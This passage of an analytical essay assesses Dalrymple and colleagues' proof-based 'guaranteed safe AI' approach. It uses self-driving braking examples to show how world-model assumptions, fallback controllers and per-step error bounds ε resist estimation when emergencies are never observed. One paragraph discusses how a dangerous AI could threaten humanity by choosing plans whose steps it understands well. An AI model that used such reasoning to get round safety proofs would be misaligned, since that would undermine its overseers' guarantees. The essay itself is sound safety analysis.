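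Knowing the laws of motion removes one kind of doubt about untried actions, because those laws apply to a first emergency stop as well as to routine braking. But they do not specify the road's grip. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers must infer such starting conditions from data and treat them with suitable caution, which does not help where everyday data contain no information about them.

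Another answer is to use a set of models, such as a set that lists many ways each person might behave. For brakes, a proof that covers every braking rate from 2 to 8 m/s² holds whichever of those rates is true, but the vehicle must keep 100 metres clear. If the set also has to cover ice, with rates down to 0.5 m/s², the distance rises to 400 metres. However wide the range, the proof still assumes that the true rate is inside it.

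Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force, but a safety proof requires accurate predictions for every action that the system or its fallback might take, while a dangerous system needs them only for the plan it chooses, and it can choose a plan whose steps it understands well.

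They reply that every safety method rests on some beliefs about the world, and add that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. Testing rests on them too. A million safe miles may suggest that a self-driving car fails less than once in a million miles, but the inference no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that testing needs no assumptions, but it does not show that all assumptions are equally well supported. Anyone can observe whether other drivers become more aggressive, while an error in the assumed braking rate stays hidden until the car first brakes hard.

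### Can anyone measure ε for a fallback?

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to put a number on the doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system should meet its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Here ε is a probability of error, not the tolerance in the smoothness argument. It must limit the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors. With ε at one in a million and n at 100,000, the result is about 90 per cent.

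Engineers can estimate ε for everyday steps. If a monitor has checked N independent steps and found no error, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/N. After three million steps without an error, that bound is about one in a million. But none of these steps is an emergency stop. N is 0 for the fallback, so the records are consistent with any error rate from 0 to 1. Averaging the two kinds of step would hide this, because almost every step is an everyday one.

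Treating the fallback separately is more informative. Assume that the everyday model is perfect and that the vehicle needs its emergency brake once in 100,000 trips. Even if the brake never worked, the chance of a failure in 10,000 trips would be about 9.5 per cent. Engineers can establish this upper limit without testing the brake, because everyday records show how often emergencies occur. To lower it, they need evidence about the brake itself. The table shows what successful trials under emergency conditions would add.

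| Successful trials, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate of the fallback (95% confidence) | Chance of a failure in 10,000 trips, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the trials are too dangerous, only the top row is available. Experts can still state an ε for the fallback based on its design, tests of its parts or experience with similar devices. That figure may be reasonable, but it depends on their judgement of how well such evidence predicts the fallback's behaviour, and no one can correct it using the system's own runs.

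Designers can make the backup depend on weaker assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state, since nobody can just switch off the controller of a moving car. In their sketch of a self-driving car, the backup has a narrower specification and its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. For the vehicle in the example, that model might assume only braking of 2 m/s², which every gentle stop tests. Engineers can measure how often that assumption fails, but the vehicle must then keep 100 metres clear instead of 25.
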